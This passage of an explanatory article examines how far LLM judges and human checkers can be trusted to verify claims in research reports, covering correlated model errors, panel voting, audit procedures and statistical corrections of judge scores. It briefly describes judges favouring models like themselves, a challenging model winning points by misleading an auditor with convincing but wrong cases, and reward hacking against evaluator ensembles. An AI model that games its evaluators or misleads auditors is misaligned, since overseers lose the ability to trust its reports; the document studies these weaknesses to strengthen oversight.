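| One judge | 885 | 30 | 3.4% |
| Both, independent errors | 821 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Both, correlation 0.3 | 840 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Both, identical errors | 885 | 30 | 3.4% |

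Agreement between judges is some evidence that a claim is true even when their errors are correlated, but more false claims remain than someone who assumed independence would expect. Requiring agreement also produces more false alarms. At a correlation of 0.3, at least one judge rejects 75 of the true claims, compared with 45 for a single judge.

The accuracy of two judges doesn't determine how many errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two judges with miss rates of 10% and 5%. Their shared miss rate would be 0.5% if their errors were independent, but it could be as high as 5% if the weaker judge missed everything the better one did.

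### Capable models make similar mistakes

Asking the same model again is the weakest kind of second opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed sets of 50 answers that models gave to the same question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was more informative for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose error rate fell from 42% to 28% when its answers agreed.

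Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. The rate was 60% on a leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on another with 349 models, where random choice would give 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

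Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since people who write tests try to make certain wrong options tempting. But a false claim in a report can also be tempting and fool two judges for the same reason. The 60% can't serve as ρ in the formula, however. Two judges that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together.

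Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of each model's confidence. For every question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results, which gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer. They then compare the average with what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

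similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28, where zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

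Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers also had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Even after they accounted for accuracy, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, so the self-preference described in the previous section extends to models that resemble the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

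Those models are now old, but newer judges still make the same mistakes as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers had expected such different designs to make different errors. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the shared errors. Not all of these were factual mistakes, since many of the criteria asked for a rating on a scale, and the judges may have applied stricter standards than the human raters did.

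### Why mixing model families barely helps

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. They used 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

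The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. They recorded the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe can pick up information that is missing from the model's answer.

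Using the models' unadjusted answers, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, partly because the models said "Yes" too readily. After the researchers adjusted the threshold so that the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did, the rate was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the main type of probe. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25).

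Pairing models from different families reduced correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the main type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But two families had only one model each, and these weaker models could appear only in mixed pairs. The table therefore covers only the three families with several models and splits shared error into the two terms of the formula.

| Probe | Pair | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Shared error |
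|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main type | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Main type | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Second type | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Second type | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation adds about half of the total. Mixing model families affects only that half, reducing it by about one percentage point at most. This gain disappeared in comparisons of models of similar size.

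The formula shows that making judges more accurate can reduce shared error more than making their errors less correlated. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both miss rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Using a less accurate judge from another company could easily increase shared error. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair on labeled claims than to choose one by company.

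Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect false claims that both models had accepted. A detector trained on labeled examples worked well on the same dataset but much less well on new ones. A simpler method ranked the claims by how unsure the less confident probe was. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. This method requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

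### Nine judges, about two votes

A larger panel seems like a natural way to dilute individual mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information *n* equally correlated opinions contain:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

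As a panel grows, its number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size has fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a citation check. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge counted as wrong if it differed from their most common answer.

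The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates was right 94% of the time. On three other tasks the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although nobody could have identified that judge without labels. Judges from the same model family were again only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, averaging 0.44 versus 0.39, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.46.

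Unanimous verdicts were more accurate than divided ones. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. But the 9.1% error rate on unanimous items is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculated for independent judges, so agreement among all nine is a much weaker reason to skip human review than it would be if they were independent.

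Part of the correlation may reflect ambiguous items, on which the models could all reasonably disagree with the human majority. When Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.7 votes. The figure could differ for long reports, because these tasks all had short inputs and a fixed set of answers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

A more ambitious idea is to work out each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without any labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Applied to claims, it works as follows:

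1. Guess which claims are true, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving reliable judges more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose three judges are each equally accurate on true and false claims and make independent errors. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies of two of them, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

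agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Three judges form three pairs, and how often each pair agrees gives three equations for the judges' three unknown accuracies, without anyone having to know which claims are true. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims, the only solution in which every judge does better than chance is accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The result depends on the judges' errors being independent among true claims and among false claims. Suppose judges A and B are right about the same 80 of 100 claims and wrong about the same 20, while judge C is right about 90 and makes independent mistakes. A and B always agree, so they win every majority vote, and the method treats their answers as the truth and estimates that both are 100% accurate. C agrees with them on about 74 claims (72 where all are right and 2 where all are wrong), so its estimated accuracy is 74%. The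 method therefore ranks the most accurate judge last, and repeating the steps doesn't change the estimates.

Milder correlation distorts the weights in the third step. If the judge in the running example accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or 3.2. Two independent acceptances would raise the odds by a factor of 10. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is only about 6, but the method still uses 10.

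The method didn't help much in Kohli's tests. Compared with a simple majority vote, it scored slightly lower on the main task (70.7%) and slightly higher on another (89.5%). Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on shared error. On the film reviews, the actual rate of shared error exceeded the estimated limit for about two-thirds of model pairs. The limit failed less often on other datasets, but nobody could have known which datasets to trust it on without labels.

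### Errors that contradictions reveal

Some shared errors can be proved without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with an opposite so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that each accept both share an error. A program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. The researchers call the fraction of pairs where this happens the "consistency floor", because the real rate of shared error can't be lower.

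Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of these pairs, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true statement and accept the false one. These answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

The floor misses more shared errors when judges contradict themselves less. With the models' original answers, it captured between 71% and 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, largely because models that are too inclined to say "Yes" accept both of two contradictory statements. After the researchers corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. For one type of probe on the questions about passages, the floor captured only 5%. A low floor can therefore mean that two judges share few errors or that they share errors without contradicting themselves.

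The check also needs a pair of statements of which exactly one is true. "Unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell" are both false if the rate stayed the same, but "unemployment rose" and "unemployment did not rise" work if they refer to the same place and period. Even a well-made pair may not expose the false claims in the KPMG study. Two judges that rely on the study would probably accept that UBS used AI agents for compliance monitoring and reject the negation, so both would be wrong without contradicting themselves.

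Disagreement between judges proves that some of their verdicts are wrong. If two judges disagree on 10 of 100 claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge has made five or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this logic by considering every set of judge error rates that fits the observed verdicts, including sets with correlated errors. This avoids Dawid and Skene's assumption that judges make errors independently, but it can't rule out that both judges were wrong about many of the 90 claims they agreed on.

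### What more verdicts can't reveal

Collecting more verdicts from the same judges doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes each judge's score as the sum of the report's real quality, an error common to all judges and an error of the judge's own. Averaging many scores reduces the judges' own errors but not the common one. If the average is 8 out of 10, the report might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 6 and every judge scores two points too high. The scores would be the same in both cases, so telling which is true requires information from outside the panel or an additional assumption.

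Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved a similar result in July 2026 for judges that choose the better of two answers. A common way to correct for a judge's love of detail is to fit a statistical model in which

strength of preference for A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (detail in A − detail in B) + effect of order.

The number *c* is the judge's bias toward detail. Suppose answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B, and the judge prefers A by 2. This could mean that A is better by 2 and the judge is unbiased, or that the answers are equally good and *c* is 2. In general, adding any amount δ per unit of detail to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from *c* leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A program that reports a "debiased" score therefore separates quality from bias by relying on a built-in assumption, usually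 that quality and detail are unrelated.

More data doesn't help estimate *c*. Xu and colleagues collected comparisons from four judges and increased the number in each set up to 26-fold, but the data still contained no information about it. A tester can measure the effect of order, however, by showing the same two answers in reverse.

The same idea leads to one of their two remedies, which is to show the judge a short and an elaborate version of the same answer. If the elaboration adds no useful content, the two versions are equal in quality, so any preference between them measures the bias. The other remedy is to get trusted verdicts on a few pairs and correct for detail only if doing so improves agreement with those verdicts. In a set of news summaries where people rated the longer ones higher, correcting without this check reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from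 52% to 43%.

LLM judges can still be useful despite these proofs, but a panel's verdicts alone can't show that the panel is reliable. Trusted human verdicts or evidence the judges didn't already have can supply the missing information.

### When two verifiers read different evidence

The correlation studies above tested models that answered from their training or from a text that every judge received. Verifiers that search for evidence could be less correlated. If one verifier confirms a tax rate on a government page and another finds it in the text of the law, their agreement is evidence about the actual rate as well as about their training. Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend using outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact calculation and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

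Evidence also makes each verifier more accurate. Kumar and colleagues' judges were much better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones when they could read the source. If evidence halves each judge's miss rate in the running example, from 30% to 15%, both judges miss about 6 of every 100 false claims instead of 15, even if the correlation stays at 0.3.

This advantage can disappear if both verifiers read the same misleading article. Suppose this happens for 20 of 100 false claims, and both verifiers accept all 20. Each verifier has an independent 12.5% chance of accepting each of the other 80. Each then accepts 30 false claims, the same number as the original judge, but both accept about 21 of them, 20 because of the shared article and about one by coincidence. The correlation is 0.58, nearly as high as the one between Claude and Gemini in Kohli's test.

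Two verifiers can share a source even when they open different websites. One might read KPMG's claim about UBS in the original study, and the other might read it in a trade publication that repeated it. Both would accept the claim, even if they were models from different companies. A statement from UBS would be independent evidence, but at least one verifier would have to look for it. Verifiers should record which pages they based each verdict on and where those pages got their information, so that a person can check whether two verifiers relied on the same source.

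## How reliable are human checkers?

Human checkers help with mistakes that several models share only if they can recognize those mistakes. While building DeepFact-Bench, a set of 944 labeled claims from 20 research reports, Huang and colleagues tested how well PhD students could check reports in their own fields without help. The students judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly.

### What the 60.8% measures

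The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, and each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper on the subject as first author. Each student wrote six research questions for three AI systems to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test used 15 reports, which implies only five experts. The students checked about 40 claims per report, knowing that some claims were tests they had to pass to receive full pay.

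Huang and colleagues made most of the test claims by altering sentences from the reports. In one sentence about soil bacteria, they changed the number of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the names of two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding. The remaining test claims were true and narrow enough to confirm from a single source. About a month later, the researchers showed the experts how the test claims had been made, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

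Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained a planted error and 23 were true. A person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, well above the experts' 60.8%, but would have a Youden's J of zero, meaning no ability to tell true claims from false ones. The experts' score is therefore not a measure of their accuracy on an ordinary report, where most claims are true.

The experts got 87 test claims right and 56 wrong. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the mistakes were planted errors that the experts accepted. They probably accepted 20 of the true claims and caught 67 of the 120 planted errors, or 56%. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims they had not altered were also unsupported. If 27% of a report's claims were false, experts with the same error rates would judge about 79% of all its claims correctly but miss about 44% of the false ones.

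For the same reason, the 60.8% can't be compared with DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% accuracy, which covers all 621 claims in the main test, not just the 143 with known answers.

Adding a second expert may help less than it seems. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that people whose specialty differed even slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the main expert, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Specialists in one branch of language-model research checked reports on a neighboring branch more slowly and made more mistakes. Checkers also became less attentive over long sessions.

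### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues responded by making the labels revisable. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. Experts label every claim on their own. These labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, who can be a person or another model, compares the model's case with the case for the existing label.
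4. If the model's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label.
5. The researchers score the model against the revised labels and keep the old version on record.

Suppose a model disagrees with 20 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts 12 of its challenges. Its score rises from 80% to 92%. If three of the accepted challenges were convincing but wrong, the model gained three of those 12 points by misleading the auditor.

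In the study, the same experts acted as auditors in three rounds, each with a stronger model than the last. The researchers didn't tell them how good each model was. They said only that both the models' verdicts and the experts' own could be wrong.

| Round | Model challenging the labels | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
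| First audit | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. At the outside experts' average pay of $30 an hour, that would be around $13 a claim. Most of the cost came from the first round, because the later rounds covered fewer claims and took less time on each.

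*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science account by members of the team, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases. That is reasonable, but the auditors may also have done better because they had evidence they hadn't found themselves and a second chance to think about each claim.

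### Who corrected whom

Huang and colleagues also recorded how experts changed their verdicts when they saw a model's verdicts. The shares match the first audit round, and the counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Expert alone | Model | Expert after audit | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
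| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

The experts reached 115 correct verdicts, compared with the 104 they would have reached by copying the model. They changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where only the model was right at first, and kept their verdicts in 19 of the 23 where only they were.

The last row shows the procedure's main weakness. When the expert and the model both accepted a planted error, there was no dispute to audit, so none of these 16 mistakes was corrected. They could be corrected only if a later model disagreed with the label.

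### Auditing fewer disputes, or letting models audit

To see whether experts could do less work, Huang and colleagues replayed the study as if the experts had audited only a random share of the disputes in each round and left the other labels unchanged.

| Disputes audited | After first audit | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
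| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing only three-quarters of the disputes lowered final accuracy by just 1.4 points, because disputes the experts skipped in one round could come up again in the next. A project with time for only one round would lose seven points. The researchers also tried changing a label only when a human auditor and a model auditor agreed. This raised accuracy by about two points after the second audit but lowered it slightly after the third, because the rule blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

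Models could act as auditors too. Each of the three models first judged the claims alone and then audited another model's verdicts. In every pairing, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the original ones. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model was the auditor, which suggests that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. But all three systems ran on OpenAI models, so the experiment didn't test whether another company's models would have caught different errors.

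Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly model auditors for future updates and to bring experts back once the updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. In a benchmark of 944 claims, models could change 47 verdicts before an expert looked at them. Until then, the hidden test claims provide some protection, because falling accuracy on them would reveal bad updates of the kind they cover.

### Are the final labels still a human check?

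The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% shows that the labels improved, at least on planted errors, but not how much of the improvement came from human judgment. The experts saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked them without a model's help, so some of the gain may have come from rechecking alone.

The drop in time is also hard to interpret. In the last two rounds, experts spent less than a third as long on each claim as they had when working alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fewer conflicts and growing familiarity with the reports, but experts who had begun to trust the models would also speed up. When the experts rechecked ordinary claims about a month later, they gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. However, they could see all the models' verdicts and reasons, so this is weak evidence that they would have reached those verdicts independently.

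A larger experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), shows why the models' influence matters. Online workers checked sentences written by Gemini. Working alone, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI verifier was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then showed different groups of workers different parts of the verifier's output and compared the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the verifier was least confident.

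When the verifier was right, workers who saw only its search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Workers who also saw the verifier's reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than workers without help when it was wrong.

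Practice didn't solve this. By a later round, workers without help had improved to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made workers less accurate than working without help.

Huang and colleagues' experts saw verdicts with reasons, the kind of help that misled the online workers. But the experts had much more expertise than the workers and had already committed to their own verdicts. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that making an initial decision can reduce overreliance on AI advice. The experts defended their correct verdicts in 19 of 23 cases, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The models in the later rounds were stronger, so their mistakes may have been harder to spot.

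The final labels are therefore probably much better than the experts' first attempts, but people and OpenAI models produced them together. This makes them suitable for testing a verifier that makes different mistakes, but less suitable for finding errors that those models share, because any error that the expert and every challenger accepted is still in the answer key.

### Asking people whether the judge was reasonable

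Many studies validate an LLM judge by showing people its verdict and asking whether they agree. This is faster than collecting independent verdicts, and it produces high agreement rates.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method to check a judge that scored the quality of research reports. Five people with research experience reviewed the judge's scores on 254 criteria across ten reports. They saw each score with the judge's reasoning and marked it "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of their 1,270 marks, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable", and the five reviewers were unanimous on 225 of the criteria.

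Endorsing a score isn't the same as arriving at it independently. A reviewer who would have given a report 6 out of 10 might still consider an 8 reasonable. The study also had no deliberately wrong scores, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have objected to one. If they endorsed every correct verdict, the 2.5% of objections equals the judge's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that they noticed. All of the following would produce the same result:

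| Judge's error rate | Errors the reviewers noticed | Verdicts endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 10% | 97.5% |

Shi and colleagues also report a score of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement suited to cases where nearly everyone gives the same answer. But the reviewers' agreement consisted almost entirely of saying yes, and they rarely objected to the same criterion. Their 32 objections covered 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria had one objector and four people who saw no problem. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, is below 0.1 when calculated from these counts. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same, so this doesn't mean the reviewers were careless.

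*RobustMAD* (2026), a study of small AI models that inspect images for defects, also showed its reviewers the judge's scores. Its researchers considered blind scoring, which they say minimizes anchoring (the pull of a number that people have already seen), but judged it too laborious. Five experts saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and the judge's score and explanation for 370 questions, and they agreed with 93.8% of the scores. Unlike Shi and colleagues' reviewers, they had a correct answer to compare with, but they still saw the score before forming an opinion.

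People can also label the claims themselves. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators each labeled a separate sample of about 100 claims, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected. The judge's verdicts matched their labels 90.2% and 95.0% of the time. These figures are lower than 97.5% but more informative, since an annotator who called every claim supported would have matched only half the verdicts.

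### A blind verdict first, then the evidence

A blind verdict is independent of the judge, but it may be wrong, as Huang and colleagues' experts showed. A verdict given after seeing the judge's case is probably more accurate but less independent. A checking procedure can collect both if it asks for them in the right order:

1. **Mix in test claims.** Add planted errors and claims known to be true, and tell the checkers that the sample contains some of each.
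2. **Record a blind verdict.** Each person gives a verdict, a confidence level and the source they relied on, without seeing the judge's output.
3. **Show the evidence.** The person reads the pages and quotations that the judge found, but not its verdict, and can revise their own.
4. **Show the verdict and reasons.** If the person and the judge still disagree, the person reads the judge's argument and decides again.
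5. **Save every version.** Each change gets a short reason, and nobody overwrites the earlier verdict.

People who recheck claims without seeing the judge's output should not use chatbots either. When Huang and colleagues had experts recheck 30 disputed claims from ExpertQA, the experts saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict, but they could use language models. They agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of the claims. DeepFact-Eval may have been right about those, but a person who consults a similar model may repeat its mistakes.

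The third step should cover claims on which the person and the judge agree, because a page the judge found can reveal an error they both made. In the first DeepFact audit, experts spent a little over half as long per claim as they had when working alone. At that rate, giving every claim a second look would add about half to the checking time. If that takes too long, checking a random sample of the agreed claims would at least show how common shared mistakes are.

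Test claims show whether the revisions are improvements. Suppose a sample includes 20 planted errors and 20 claims known to be true, and the checkers do as follows:

| | Blind | After evidence | After verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| True claims accepted | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The evidence clearly helped the checkers, but the judge's argument led them to catch one more error and reject two more true claims. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the tester would need to combine results from several reports before dropping the fourth step. This comparison was possible only because the study kept the checkers' earlier verdicts as well as their final ones.

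The most useful planted errors are those that the judge accepts, because they show whether people can resist a wrong verdict. A tester can find them by running the judge on a large batch of planted errors beforehand, then giving the human checkers some that it missed. If people catch these errors before seeing the judge's verdict and reasons but accept them afterward, the tester shouldn't use their revised verdicts to evaluate that judge.

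## How can a small human sample correct the judge's score?

A judge can grade all 1,000 claims in the running example, but its score will be off by an unknown amount. Having people check 200 of the same claims gives a direct estimate of the true share, but with a wide margin of error. Several statistical methods combine the two, using the 200 labels in different ways, and the oldest can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone.

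### Why the raw score is biased

If θ (theta) is the share of claims that are true, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity, the first section's formula for the judge's score becomes

expected score = θ·*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

For the judge in the running example (*q*₁ = 0.95, *q*₀ = 0.70), the size and direction of the error depend on how good the reports are.

| True share | Expected score | Error (points) |
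|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 82.0% | +2.0 |
| 85.7% | 85.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel only when θ is (1 − *q*₀)/((1 − *q*₀) + (1 − *q*₁)), which here is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%. Its score is too high for reports with a θ below that value and too low for those above it.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the judge's bias, and it can make the score more misleading. With 1,000 claims, the usual 95% margin of error is ±2.0 points, so the interval around a score of 88.5% still includes the true value of 90%. With 10,000 claims, the margin is ±0.6 points, and the interval no longer includes 90%.

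A judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees well with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies in which a biased judge compared equally good systems. A sound test should falsely find a difference in about 5% of such studies. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time. A likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

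### Undoing the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. The formula for the expected score can be rearranged as

expected score = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀).

Subtracting 1 − *q*₀ from both sides and dividing by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 gives

θ = (score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the running example, the corrected score is (0.885 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.585/0.65 = 90%. The correction first subtracts the 30 points that the judge would give a set of entirely false claims. It then divides the result by Youden's J, the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences.

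Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rapid HIV test in a survey of pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve of 225 participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Many of the positives could therefore have been false, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

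A tester who corrects a judge's score has the same problem, because people have to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for the variance of the corrected share:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²·*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²·*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the judge's score on *n* claims, and the calibration set contains *m*₀ false and *m*₁ true claims. The three terms in the brackets are the chance variation in the score, in the estimated specificity and in the estimated sensitivity. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the first term. Because the bracketed sum is divided by J², a judge with a J of 0.2 gives an interval five times as wide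 as the sum alone would.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a score of 30% on an unlimited number of items. They estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 calibration items, split equally between true and false. This example is unusually favorable because the corrected share is zero, and the half of the interval that falls below zero doesn't count. Even so, their full formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 100 items of each kind and just under 0.1 for 200 of each, so their estimate of 200 may refer to each kind rather than the total. If the judge's score were 50%, 100 items of each kind would give an interval about 0.21 wide.

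Lee and colleagues also show that an unequal split between true and false claims can be more efficient. For the judge in the running example, their rule gives about 48 false and 152 true claims in a set of 200. That narrows the interval only slightly compared with a random sample, from ±6.2 to ±6.0 points, and the tester would need to know which claims were false before choosing them.

### Starting from the human average

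Prediction-powered inference (PPI) approaches the problem from the other direction. It starts with the share of claims that people found true, then uses the judge to work out whether the sample was unusually good or bad. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added an adjustable weight, λ (lambda), for the judge's contribution:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's score on unchecked claims − judge's score on checked claims).

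With λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the judge's scores, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI. PPI++ sets λ to the value that should give the narrowest interval.

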